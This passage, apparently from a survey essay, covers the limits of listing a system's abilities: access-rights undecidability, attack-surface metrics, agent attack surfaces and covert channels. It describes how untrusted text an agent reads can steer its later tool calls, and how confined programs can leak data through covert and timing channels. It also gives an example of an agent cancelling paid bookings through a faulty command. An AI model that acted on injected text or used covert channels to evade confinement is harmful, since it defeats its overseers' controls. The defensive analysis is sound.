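### Learning the rules by questioning the agent

When nobody has written down the rules, it may be possible to learn them from the agent's behaviour. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents a method for this that treats the agent as a black box. One of its examples is a café robot with a command for picking up an item. A new user would know the command's name but not its requirements or effects. The robot must be at the same place as the item, with an empty arm and a charged battery. The command then succeeds 70% of the time, drains the battery 20% of the time and does nothing the other 10%.

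The method starts from the names of the robot's commands and a list of conditions that may be true or false, such as "the arm is empty". For each command and condition, it considers three possibilities: the condition must be true beforehand, must be false, or doesn't matter. It does the same for the command's effects. It then searches for instructions for which two versions of the model predict different outcomes, has the agent carry them out in a simulator, and discards the version that was wrong. For instance, to find out whether picking something up requires an empty arm, it could send the robot, already holding a plate, to a table and tell it to pick up a can.

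The robot has three commands and the vocabulary has five kinds of fact, which gives at least 30 entries to settle. Each entry has three possible values, so there are at least 3^30 possible models, or about 206 trillion. The method settles one entry at a time, so it doesn't have to go through every model. It then estimates the probabilities by counting how often each effect occurred. Verma and colleagues tested it on five simulated agents, including a driver and an elevator controller. It matched the accuracy at which an earlier method levelled off, using at most 4% as many observations.

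They also prove when the learned model is correct. If the vocabulary contains only facts that appear in a true description of the agent, everything the model lists is possible. If it contains all such facts, the model also leaves nothing out. Completeness therefore depends on the vocabulary and the list of commands. If the café's vocabulary had no word for spilling, the model could not list the conditions under which the robot spills coffee. The probabilities become exact as the number of repetitions grows without limit, provided the effects can be told apart. The proofs assume that the environment is fully visible and does not change on its own, and that the agent's behaviour can be described in the chosen form.

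*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* describes an earlier method that doesn't need to be given the names of the capabilities. In one test, an agent plays a simple game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. Its basic actions are keystrokes, which mean little to a user. The method translates recordings of play into words such as "next to" and "alive", and treats each change in the description as a possible capability. It can find "defeat the monster" this way without anyone having named it. The method is guaranteed to find every capability only if it has unlimited observations. If a capability shows up in one recording in 10,000, the method still has a 37% chance of missing it after 10,000 recordings.

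The method then asks the agent to get from one situation to another and records whether it succeeds. Agents that followed a fixed policy failed many of these requests because the requested route did not match the policy. Such a failure shows what the agent does under its current policy, but not that it would fail if it were pursuing a different goal. So it is again hard to tell whether the agent has tried.

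In the newest work in this line, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems that may include foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents. They generate test tasks with a search technique from game-playing programs and prove that the learned capability models are sound, complete and convergent. These models still describe capabilities as preconditions and effects in a fixed vocabulary, which suits an agent with a stable repertoire better than one that writes its own programs.

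### When an agent can create new things

Methods based on a fixed list of facts have trouble with a system that keeps creating new objects. Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents, when many users began to share one computer. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine how far a user's access rights might spread.

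Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, which is usually a running program, and a column for each object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object, such as *read* or *own*. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data. The command that gives Joe a right works only if Sam owns the file.

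A system leaks a right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. All sharing counts as a leak, so not every leak is bad. Before giving Joe access, Sam would remove all trusted users, including Sam, from the table and check whether the remaining users could pass the right on to a stranger.

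If commands only added rights, this would be a closure problem. Each statement such as "Joe may read Data" would be a capability, each command applied to particular users and files would be a rule, and the counting algorithm would find everything reachable. This approach fails when commands can also delete rights, because a right needed for a later step may be gone by then. Creating new users or files is a more serious problem, because the list of possible statements then has no end.

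Harrison and colleagues made the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Its instructions specify what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

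The imitation uses rights as symbols:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is a further right, held by the subject at the position of the head.
- A special right marks the last cell created so far.

Suppose the machine, on reading *X* in state *q*, writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights *q* and *X* over itself and that another subject owns it. It then replaces both rights with *Y* and gives the owner the right *p* over itself. When the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject, so the tape can grow without limit. At most one command applies at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the final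 state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right might leak could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The safety question is thus undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system. It is undecidable even for some single systems, if the algorithm must handle every possible starting table. The undecidability arises from how a system grants and removes rights, even if no one runs an ordinary program.

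### How restrictions change the answer

The question becomes decidable if each command may carry out only one operation. Creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, so under this restriction a new file starts with no rights attached, and creating more files does not help anyone cause a leak. Harrison and colleagues show that with *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects, the shortest leak then takes at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps. For four rights, three subjects and five objects, that is 97 steps, and an algorithm can in principle try every sequence up to that length. When the commands are part of the input, finding a leak is NP-complete, so a leak is easy to check once found, but finding one can apparently take exponential time. Harrison and colleagues add that these systems are too limited to be realistic.

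If commands may have several operations but cannot create anything, the problem is also decidable. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and the known methods can take exponential time. The small table with three subjects, five objects and four rights already has 2^60 possible states, or more than a quintillion. Real computers have finite disks and cannot create objects for ever, so the safety question is decidable in principle for any real machine, but not necessarily in practice.

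Decades later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The original proof for single-operation commands ignores deletions because it wrongly assumes that they cannot help cause a leak. If Joe has a right, loses it and then gets it back, the original definition counts this as a leak, because the right enters a cell that did not contain it just before. This leak could not have happened without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li give a corrected proof with a somewhat higher limit, which is 168 steps for the small table.

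Their second correction concerns whether a right can leak to one particular object. The 1976 paper converts this into the general question, but the conversion fails in several cases, such as when the object does not exist yet, like a settings file that a web browser creates when it first runs. Tripunitara and Li suggest a more natural definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear where it was absent at the start. Joe regaining an old right would no longer count. They prove that safety remains undecidable under this definition, including for a particular user and a particular file. The choice of definition still matters for an inventory, because whoever writes one has to decide whether an outcome that only restores an earlier situation counts as new.

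Also in 1976, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published an algorithm that decides safety in a more specialised model, take-grant, which has a small fixed set of rules. A subject with a *take* right over another can copy the other's rights, and a subject with a *grant* right can give its own rights to the other. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. If everyone in the system is a subject and everyone cooperates, a right can reach a user exactly when a chain of take and grant links, in either direction, connects that user to someone who already has it. The algorithm checks this in time proportional to the size of the graph of subjects and their rights. The safety question becomes undecidable when commands can also test for arbitrary combinations of rights, which lets them imitate a computer, but the ability to create objects does not make it undecidable by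 itself.

In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for a modern system, Next Generation Access Control. In this American standard, a user can reach a file if a suitable path connects them in a graph. Deciding safety is coNP-complete if each command performs a single operation and the supply of users, files and attributes is finite. The difficulty arises because creating one link can rule out another.

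Tan and colleagues also designed an algorithm that uses the structure of these conflicts. Ignoring smaller factors, in the worst case it has to check about 1.45^*n* combinations of *n* possible links, compared with 2^*n* for a naive search. For 50 links, that is about 117 million instead of a quadrillion. Sensible security rules come close to this worst case. For example, a rule that nobody may both prepare and authorise pay cheques makes an organisation safer, but it creates mutually exclusive roles, which make that safety harder to compute.

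### What Rice's theorem adds

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies a similar limit to the programs that an agent might run. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever print the names of absent singers could also tell whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To test a program *P*, it would check a new program that runs *P*, ignores its output, and then prints the names. The new program prints them only if *P* stops. So nobody can build a filter for the choir's interpreter that admits every harmless program and blocks every harmful one, although a filter that also blocks doubtful programs is still possible. The theorem also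 assumes unlimited time and memory. If the interpreter cuts every program off after ten seconds, the choir can learn what one program does on given data by running it in isolation, but it could never try all possible programs this way.

### Proving a leak and proving safety

These theorems don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the study of programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it allows two readings of the same text, but people can prove that a particular language, such as Algol, has an unambiguous grammar. Most programming languages pass a standard test for this. Harrison and colleagues hoped to find an equally useful test for access rights but found only the one for single-operation commands.

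Tripunitara and Li give an example of a system with a short safety proof. Alice owns a file, and users can create as many new subjects and files as they like. Only one command gives anyone the right to read a file, and the person giving that right must already be able to read the file. At the start, nobody can read anything. The first person to get the right to read a file would have to receive it from someone who already had it, so nobody can ever get it. The proof covers infinitely many sequences of commands without listing any of them.

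However, a short proof like this is not guaranteed to exist. If a single-operation system is unsafe, a list of the commands that cause the leak is enough to prove it, and that list is never very long. If the system is safe, Harrison and colleagues think it likely that no proof method always gives a short proof. They rely on the widely believed conjecture that NP and coNP are different, which roughly means that some statements have short proofs when they are true but not when they are false.

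For systems with no restrictions, the imbalance is stronger and does not depend on a conjecture. A program can try longer and longer sequences of commands and will eventually find a leak if one exists. If there is no leak, the search never ends, and nobody can tell from its failure so far whether to stop. Amthor (2017), in *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models*, accepts this limit and tries to make the search faster. The method first works out which commands supply rights that other commands require, then tries sequences that follow these links towards the right in question. It was designed for leaks that appear only after a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. Amthor adapts it to SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system. Any leak the method finds is certain, and the sequence of commands helps engineers find the cause,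 but a search that finds nothing does not confirm that the system is safe.

Sharkey and colleagues observed the same imbalance in tests of AI agents. But access rights can be checked without relying on tests alone, because the rules are written down and someone can reason about them directly, as in the example of Alice's file.

### Rights are not skills

The theorems about access matrices concern what a system allows. Harrison and colleagues left ordinary computation out of their model to study only who has access to what. If a right can leak through a sequence of 97 commands, the analysis shows that the system permits the sequence, but not that a particular agent could find it or carry it out.

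A safety proof that leaves out the model's skill can also stay valid when the model changes. If the choir proves that its agent has no route to anyone except the secretary, the proof still holds after the developer switches to a far more capable model, as long as the tools and rules stay the same and work as described. Evidence that the old model could not compose a motet would not apply to the new one.

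## What does counting a system's entry and exit points leave out?

A safety proof like the one for Alice's file is possible only if someone has written down every rule of the system. Large programs rarely come with such rules, and their code contains mistakes that nobody has found. In the early 2000s, security researchers began counting the parts of a system through which an outsider can send data in or get data out, which is easier than searching for every flaw. Together, these parts make up the system's attack surface. A similar count for agents might limit what outsiders could make an agent do, without anyone having to list the agent's abilities.

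### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Companies commonly judged whether a new release of a program was more secure than the last by counting the bugs in its code or its appearances in public security bulletins. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003) objected to both methods in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. A count of known bugs misses undiscovered bugs that an attacker may use, and it treats trivial and serious bugs alike. A count of bulletins ignores how each machine is set up.

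Howard, Pincus and Wing counted features that attackers are especially likely to use. Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, had already listed 17 such features for Windows, including open sockets (connection points for other computers), services that start automatically, and guest accounts. Pincus and Wing noticed that the list left out the components that run scripts in web pages and emails, so the three researchers added three entries. They also named several other omissions but did not fix them.

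Each feature had a weight, such as 1.0 for an open socket and 0.4 for a service, plus 0.8 if the service ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. Applying security checklists lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored lower than its predecessors, and switching on its web server raised the score only slightly. These results matched experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines set up according to the checklists.

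The totals can mislead, however. A machine with ten open sockets and no web handlers gets the same total as one with ten web handlers and no sockets, although the two are open to different attacks. Howard and colleagues therefore recommended comparing one kind of feature at a time, and only between versions of the same system. They called it a big mistake to use the counts to rank Windows against Linux.

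### A definition for any program

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced the hand-picked list with general definitions. A program consists of methods, named pieces of code that each do a particular job. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside the system, and an exit point if it sends data out. It can receive or send data directly, for example by reading a file, or indirectly, through another method. A channel is a means of connecting to the system, such as a socket. An untrusted data item is stored data, such as a file or a cookie, that the system reads or writes and an outsider can also use.

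The attack surface is the triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩, where *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels and *I* the set of untrusted data items. Its size is three sums, one for each set:

⟨ Σ *d*(*m*)/*e*(*m*), Σ *d*(*c*)/*e*(*c*), Σ *d*(*i*)/*e*(*i*) ⟩

Here *d* is the damage an attacker could do by using the item, and *e* is the effort needed to get the access rights to use it. A method that runs with full control of the machine has a high *d*. A method that only logged-in users can call has a higher *e* than one that anyone can call.

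For example, every file in the mail server Courier has *d* = 1, and the method counts each file once for reading and once for writing. Of the 140 entries, 74 require full administrator rights (*e* = 5), 13 require a login (*e* = 3), and 53 are open to everyone (*e* = 1). The sum is 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. The open entries are a minority but contribute almost three-quarters of the sum.

Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer servers:

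| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (file transfer) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of these figures are miscalculated. The published counts and weights give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's, but neither correction changes which server has the smaller surface. No server does better than its rival on all three sums, so an administrator has to decide which sum matters most.

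The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change which system has the larger attack surface. When the values for different privileges were close together and those for access rights were far apart, ProFTPD's methods scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD's 444.6. With different weights, ProFTPD's methods scored higher, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. The ranking of the mail servers hardly ever changed, because Courier had far more entry and exit points.

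To check their assumptions, the researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the measure, and 85% agreed about data items. Only 70% accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely attackers are to use something, and 20% disagreed.

The researchers also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which yielded 202 observations because many covered several flaws or several versions of Windows. All 202 involved a method, which is unsurprising because a bulletin describes a flaw in code; 170 involved a channel and 108 a data item. More informatively, Microsoft tended to rate a flaw as more severe if the code had high privileges, and as less severe if an attacker needed more access rights to reach it. This supports the direction of the weights, but neither check tested whether attackers break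 into higher-scoring systems more often.

### Why the counts are too low

Manadhata and colleagues describe their measure as relative, so a value of 522 is meaningful only when compared with the value for a similar system. The measure does not count vulnerabilities, and a program with a large surface may have few of them. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. Effort refers only to access rights. Because the measure requires no assumptions about an attacker's skill, it doesn't go out of date when attackers become more capable, and the same is true of a proof about permissions.

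More seriously, the researchers could not find all the entry points. They had no tool that could trace data from one method to the next, so they could not identify indirect entry and exit points automatically. They found only some of the indirect entry points for the mail servers and none for the file-transfer servers. They identified channels and files by watching default installations run, which misses anything a program opens only in unusual circumstances. They acknowledge that their results are underestimates.

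In principle, the indirect entry points are a closure whose rules are the paths that data takes between methods. Overlooking one of these paths may leave out a method and everything beyond it. An underestimate may do little harm when a developer compares two versions of a program, because it is likely to affect both. It is much worse for someone who wants to rule out an outcome, because the outcome may depend on an entry point missing from the count.

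In a later project with the software company SAP, described in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing automated more of the measurement. They offered developers two ways to trace which methods call which others. One was precise but too slow for large programs, and the other worked on large programs but overestimated the surface. They left finding indirect entry points automatically to future work. The surface of the SAP component they studied grew over three versions from 4,649 to 4,687 and then to 5,298 as developers added features, even though the third version removed public access to one interface.

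### What changes when the program is an agent

All these measurements assume that the methods exist before the program runs. An agent's developer can fix the tools in advance, but the model selects which to call and may write new programs for the agent's interpreter to run. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues conclude in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that there is "no fixed program to analyze".

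An ordinary mail server stores an email without acting on its contents, but an agent may change its plans because of something it reads. This is often useful. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a reported software problem, and the agent finds that the problem depends on another one and summarises both. They compare this to a program that loads new code while running. A web browser can usually identify which site a script came from, but it is hard to establish where an agent's instructions came from.

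For the choir's agent, the direct entry points would be the file reader and whatever receives the secretary's requests, and the messaging tool would be an exit point. Once the agent has read an attendance file, the file's text is in the same prompt as the secretary's instructions and may influence every later call. The interpreter and the messaging tool then also become indirect entry points. A cautious analyst can therefore assume that anything the agent reads may affect anything it does afterwards, instead of tracing the data, which is difficult. This avoids the underestimate, but the count then hardly distinguishes one tool from another.

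The 2026 position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines an action boundary as the interfaces through which an agent reads or affects protected resources, including files, commands, the network and stored data. A developer can list these interfaces without predicting what the model will decide, and can enforce access rules there.

### Five surfaces, ten surfaces or a number of tools

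Researchers who map the attack surface of agents disagree on what to count. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent while it runs, and lists five, including the agent's memory. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the medium- and high-risk tools that the agent can see at each step. The paper also gives a weighted version, because the simple count treats transferring money and editing a calendar entry as equally serious. Even the weighted version counts a code interpreter as a single entry, as a list of tools does.

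Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed earlier research, identified ten surfaces and grouped them into eight classes. They also propose measuring the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In the choir's case, an attendance file can influence the prompt and the prompt can influence the interpreter, so the distance is two. The measure treats every step as equally difficult and assumes the graph stays fixed during use. If an agent connects to a new server during a task, the true distance may become shorter than the recorded one.

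Maps based on published research also omit what that research has missed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides the attack surface into layers and assigns research papers to them. This shows where researchers have looked, but a layer with few papers might be safe or neglected.

### Measuring real tools and programs

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for three abilities: taking in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. A language model and human reviewers marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky based on their descriptions. The researchers then ran the tools and confirmed 1,062. Of these, 487 take in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out.

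Only 19 of the confirmed tools have more than one of these abilities, so a reviewer who checks tools one at a time would seldom see all three together. There are about 37.6 million ways to choose one tool for each ability. The confirmed total is probably too low, because some tools depend on outside services that the researchers could not control. The census also covered only servers packaged to run directly.

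Another approach is to examine an agent's source code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that draws a graph of an agent program's models, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email with human approval. The code shows that this handover is possible but not whether it will happen. The graph therefore includes every connection the code permits, which overestimates what the program will do.

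Wang and colleagues applied the software to 5,399 Python projects. In 238 of them (4.4%), they found a path by which text in a prompt could influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool. On 60 projects, the software typically found 17 components and 28 connections per project, while two earlier programs found at most four components and two connections. It recognises 143 programming constructs from five popular toolkits, so its graph may lack a tool that a developer adds in some other way, even if it contains too many connections.

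The study excludes general-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, which are especially hard to analyse from code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) explains that because the model chooses each step, code analysis alone generally cannot identify which tool brought in harmful data, even after an incident. A sensitive operation in the code is also weak evidence of danger. According to *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), its presence does not show that the agent controls it, that untrusted data can reach it or that its safeguards are inadequate.

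### One agent in detail

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, modelled a single deployment, in which a developer who runs an online booking service uses OpenClaw to answer customers and work with the database. They identified seven assets to protect, four sources of threat and nine harmful outcomes, eight of which they rated high impact. In one scenario, cutting the agent's command tool off from the network left the risk at the highest rating, because data could still leave through other exit points. The rating fell to moderate only after they added controls on those exit points too.

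This map is specific enough to guide a developer, but it may be incomplete. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it can include only threats that the analyst already knows about or that published catalogues list. The likelihoods are expert judgements, and the method does not yet cover several agents working together. The method also rates each objective by its easiest path, which may underestimate the risk when several moderately difficult paths interact.

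Counting the ways attackers can get in leaves out accidents, which are one of the four threat sources. In one example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. Closing entry points to outsiders would not have prevented this, because no outsider was involved. Giving the agent read-only access would have prevented it, but would also have stopped the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings.

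## What did the search for covert channels establish?

The attack-surface measure of Manadhata and colleagues leaves out side channels, such as leaks through timing. Computer scientists had been trying to list similar leaks since the early 1970s. They concentrated on covert channels, in which information flows through a mechanism that nobody designed to carry it. This is probably the longest-running attempt to list the unintended abilities of programs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so most of these abilities are not bugs in the usual sense.

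### The confinement problem

Suppose the choir sends its attendance files to a company whose program analyses them. The program has to read the files, so access rights cannot keep the data from it, but the choir wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on to the company. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named this the confinement problem. The choir will probably never find out about a leak, whereas a miscalculation would leave wrong averages as evidence.

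Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels into three kinds:

- **Storage** that the confined program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels**, which the program is supposed to use but which can carry more than intended, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

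Later researchers also applied the word "covert" to many storage channels, and called channels that depend on delays "timing channels".

A rule forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but the rule is impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call. Lampson instead proposed trusting the operating system to block every channel. The number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so in principle someone could list and block them all. But Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. The paper's six examples covered everything Lampson had been able to think of. For customers who could accept some leakage, it was cheaper to limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

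### Listing channels with a table

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search more systematic. It uses a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for each operation a program can request. Each cell records whether the operation observes the attribute, changes it, or both.

Kemmerer's main example is a small file system in which a program needs permission to read a file before opening it, and permission to write to a file before locking it. This is part of the table, with half of the operations left out:

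| Attribute | Read | Write | Open | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | observes | changes | | |
| Whether the file is locked | | observes | observes | observes, changes |
| Who has the file open | observes | | observes, changes | observes |
| Security classes | | | observes | observes |

An attribute can carry information only if one program can change it and another can observe it. The security classes cannot carry information because no operation changes them. The file's contents can, but the access rules already control who may read and write them. However, a program that may only read the file can change who has it open, and a program that may only write to the file can observe this by trying to lock it. Information could then flow from the reader to the writer, which the access rules do not allow.

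*Write* checks whether the file is locked, and *Lock* locks it only after checking whether anyone has it open, so *Write* indirectly observes who has the file open. Kemmerer adds indirect observations like this to the table until no new ones appear, which makes the finished table a closure. An analyst then examines each remaining combination, which may duplicate a permitted route, reveal nothing useful, connect a program only to itself, or be a potential channel. In the full example, programs can both change and observe five of the ten attributes, and two of those five turned out to be potential channels.

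The method also worked on a real system, a secure network front end. The fastest channel it found there could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20. The developers redesigned the system to block the channels or slow them down.

Kemmerer wrote that the method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. The table can include only what the system's description mentions. The English description in the example places no limit on how many programs can have a file open. A real computer has to store the list of those programs in finite space, and the error that appears when the list is full may create another channel. Kemmerer also wrote that deciding whether a potential channel could work takes imagination and insight.

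### What the Orange Book required

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, required a search for covert channels for its higher security ratings. From class B2 upwards, developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum capacity of each one they found. Class B3 added timing channels, and the highest class, A1, required formal methods. The system also had to be able to record events that might involve a storage channel, although nobody had to switch the recording on.

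The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) advised developers on meeting these requirements and acknowledged how incomplete the lists could be. An analyst who has only the system's manuals may have to guess. Formal specifications are better, but they omit a good deal of real code, such as code for debugging or monitoring performance. Analysing the source code may reveal every storage channel except those in the hardware, but doing this by hand for one system, Secure Xenix, took two programmer-years.

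The guide compares two analyses of three variables in this system. One applied Kemmerer's method to the manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code. The analysis of the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third of them for another.

Other methods produced many false alarms, and an analyst has to examine each one by hand. One tool, which traced how information moves through a specification, could not prove that 68 flows in a system called SCOMP were safe, but only 14 of them led to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and 116 of them were false alarms.

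### Measuring what a channel can carry

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it could carry information. If *N*(*t*) is the number of different messages that take exactly time *t* to send, the capacity in bits per second is

*C* = lim (log₂ *N*(*t*)) / *t* as *t* grows without limit.

Suppose a channel carries two symbols, one of which takes one second to send and the other two. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that take *t* seconds. Every message ends in one symbol or the other, so *N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2). These are the Fibonacci numbers, which eventually grow by a factor of about 1.618 each second, so the channel's capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. A simpler estimate assumes that both symbols are equally common, which gives one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits per second. The guide recommends the first method because it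 gives the true maximum. It also tells analysts to assume no noise, no other running programs and no time lost coordinating the two sides, so the result is an upper limit however clever the sender is.

The Orange Book's guidelines recommended different treatment at different capacities:

| Maximum capacity | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Accept |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Remove if possible, otherwise audit |
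| Above 1 bit per second | Remove if possible, otherwise reduce to 1 or less where possible, and audit |

Covert-channel rates above 100 bits per second seemed inappropriate in a secure computer because old terminals ran at about that speed. The threshold of 1 bit per second reflected a judgement that most environments could tolerate that rate. According to the National Computer Security Center, no specific policy justified the two lower thresholds.

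Two examples in the guide show that such a threshold is a poor measure of harm. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and the guide considers this threat negligible. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, which the guidelines treat as barely worth attention, could leak a key in less than 11 minutes.

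### Why evaluators settled for a limit

Evaluators could not realistically require a system to have no covert channels, because programs that share hardware can affect one another. According to a recollection of the Multics operating system on the website Multicians, any dynamically shared resource is a channel. The guide also treats some channels as fundamental, because they appear under any specification whenever programs share processors, memory or other hardware.

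Developers could remove many of the other channels, but often only by wasting resources or breaking existing programs. Giving each program a fixed share of memory closes one channel but wastes whatever memory a program does not use. The operating system UNIX does not allow a program to delete a folder that still contains files, so a failed attempt can reveal that the folder is not empty. Changing this rule would break programs that rely on it. Slowing a channel down was often less disruptive. One technique, "fuzzy time", blurs the clock that programs can see, and it reduced one system's performance by only 5–6%.

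Evaluators asked developers to show that each known channel carried at most a stated amount. Someone could check this claim, unlike a claim that no channels existed, but it was much weaker. It did not cover undiscovered channels. The Orange Book also did not require developers to consider several channels used together, although the guide recommended doing so. Ten channels of 0.09 bits per second would each fall below the lowest threshold, but together they could carry 0.9 bits per second.

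### Proving that no information flows

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the absence of information flow without referring to channels. Their definition, noninterference, treats a system as a machine that receives inputs from several users and returns outputs. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from user *Y*, and let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* then receives. Let *w*/*X* be the same sequence without any of user *X*'s inputs. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

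*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

For example, suppose two users, *X* and *Y*, share a printer that numbers its jobs. If *X* prints twice and *Y* then prints once, *Y*'s job is number 3. Without *X*'s jobs it would have been number 1, so *X* interferes with *Y*. If the printer numbers each user's jobs separately, *Y*'s first job is number 1 whether or not *X* has printed anything, and *Y* can't learn anything about *X* from the numbers.

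The definition covers infinitely many sequences, but as with the proof about Alice's file, it is enough to show that no single step can break a property. Two states of the machine are *Y*-equivalent if *Y* can't tell them apart, now or after any further inputs. Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that *X* is noninterfering with *Y* exactly when every input from *X* leaves the machine in a state *Y*-equivalent to the one before it.

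A proof of noninterference rules out every channel that affects the outputs in the definition, including channels nobody has thought of. If those outputs do not include the machine's response time, the proof does not cover timing channels.

In 1993 the method was still impractical to apply by hand to large systems, and automated tools could not yet handle them. Twenty years later, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published a proof in *seL4* for a real operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The proof covers seL4's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step. It took about 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof that the code meets its specification. That earlier proof had taken 25 person-years.

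The theorem concerns programs in separate partitions, with rules about which partitions may send information to which. Even if every program is malicious and they all work together, they cannot use the memory, processor registers or kernel data in the model to break those rules. The theorem holds only if the kernel is set up in a certain way. For example, devices may not access memory directly, and nobody may remove communication links between partitions while the system is running.

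Trying to prove that there were no channels also uncovered some, including ones that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition might be able to detect whether another still held a reference. The researchers ruled this out by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions.

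The theorem does not cover timing channels. Murray and colleagues mention delays caused by shared caches and devices, and a partition that runs past its allotted time. They argue that nobody can completely prevent such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can expect is to reduce their capacity according to the risk. So the strongest result in this field proves that one class of channel is absent, but timing channels can only be limited in the kind of way Lampson had suggested 40 years earlier.

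### A channel in the hardware

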